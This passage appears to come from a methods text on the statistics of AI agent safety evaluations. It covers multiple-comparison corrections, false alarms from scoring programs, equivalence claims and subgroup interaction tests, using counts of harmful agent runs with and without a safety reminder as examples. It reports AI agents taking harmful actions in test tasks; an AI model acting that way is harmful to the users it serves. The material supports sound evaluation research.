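The averages also depend heavily on one model. Seed 2.1 Turbo had 31 harmful runs without the reminder and 15 with it, while the total for the other five models rose from 8 to 15. These counts suggest that a reminder helps some models more than others, but a pattern found by picking out Turbo after seeing the data needs a new test to confirm it. The four strongest models had nine harmful runs in total, so the experiment shows almost nothing about how reminders affect them.

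Every run received a score, so missing data are not a concern. The accuracy of those scores is harder to assess. On test cases designed to fool it, the scoring program missed 12 of 170 harmful actions and flagged 5 of 114 harmless cases. At that false alarm rate, false alarms could account for nearly 60 of the 69 runs scored as harmful. The false alarm rate must be much lower on at least some models' runs, because the program flagged none of Gemini 4's 232 runs.

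Another result shows why the analysis has to be fixed in advance. After the experiment, Zhao and Lin found problems in four tasks. Without those tasks, the effect when evidence is in several records rises to 3.0 points, and its 95% interval, 0.6 to 5.7, excludes zero. The Holm-adjusted P value is still 0.08. The results differ because only the P value is adjusted for the three comparisons. A 98.3% interval, which adjusts for all three, would run from about −0.1 to 6.1. Zhao and Lin keep the original estimate as their result because they chose the exclusion after seeing the data.

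The experiment supports the conclusion that a reminder changes the average harm rate of these six models by less than about 5 points on tasks like these, but it does not establish that reminders are useless.

### Why many nulls do not add up to "no effect"

Zhao and Lin also reworded requests, reordered irrelevant records and changed the number of steps that agents could take. None of the 15 comparisons was significant after Holm's adjustment, but most of the results were inconclusive at a 5-point margin, so Zhao and Lin make no general claim of robustness. When agents had half the steps, for example, the share of task pairs handled correctly fell by 4.8 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.7 to a rise of 0.3.

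Adjusting for multiple tests makes a set of nulls even less surprising. Suppose there are 15 independent comparisons like the running example, each with a true difference of 1 point and a standard error of 0.82. For Holm's method to find any difference significant, the smallest P value must be below 0.05/15, and each comparison has about a 4% chance of a P value that low. All 15 comparisons would therefore come out null in about half of such sets, even though every difference is real.

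A different measure can also reveal effects that a series of null results misses. In Li and colleagues, seven of the nine model families show no significant change in violation rate, but in three of those seven (GLM, MiniMax and Gemini) the average severity score fell, with intervals that exclude zero. The newer models' violations may have been less serious, though not clearly less frequent. But two measures across nine families give 18 intervals, which would need an adjustment for multiple comparisons too.

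An evaluator can claim that all 15 effects are smaller than 5 points without correcting for multiple comparisons, because the claim requires every test to pass at the usual level. But an evaluator who claims equivalence only for the comparisons that passed needs a correction, since with enough attempts some will pass by luck.

### Comparing two halves of a test set

After a null overall result, an evaluator may look for a difference in part of the test set, such as tasks that involve payments. Medical researchers do the same with subgroups of patients. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* explains that a separate test in each subgroup addresses the wrong hypothesis. The right hypothesis is that the effect differs between subgroups, and testing it requires an interaction test, which compares the difference in one subgroup with the difference in another.

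Such tests need far more data. Suppose the 500 tasks in the running example consist of 250 payment tasks and 250 calendar tasks, with similar discordance in each half. The standard error of A's failure rate minus B's grows as follows:

| Quantity | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Difference over all 500 tasks | 0.82 |
| Difference within one half | 0.82 × √2 = 1.16 |
| Difference between the two halves' differences | 1.16 × √2 = 1.64 |

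The last standard error is twice the first, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. Detecting that the difference is 1 point larger for payments than for calendars therefore takes about 10,700 tasks, compared with 2,700 to detect a 1-point difference between A and B.

Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found the same factor in simulated clinical trials. A trial with 80% power for the overall effect had only 29% power for an interaction of the same size. The simple formula also gives 29%, since an overall effect 2.80 standard errors from zero corresponds to an interaction only 1.40 standard errors from zero.

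*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* reports that an interaction test has at least as much power as the overall test once the interaction is twice the overall effect. In the example, this would mean that A fails 2 points more often than B on payments and as often as B on calendars. The report adds that smaller interactions are much more likely in practice.

The fourfold rule assumes that the two halves contain different tasks. In the reminder experiment, every task appeared with its evidence both in one place and in several, so part of the task noise cancelled. The standard error of the difference between the two effects was about 1.5 points, whereas two separate sets of tasks with the same precision would have given about 2.0. An evaluator who plans to test whether an effect depends on a feature of the tasks can therefore save a lot of testing by writing each task in both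 forms from the start.
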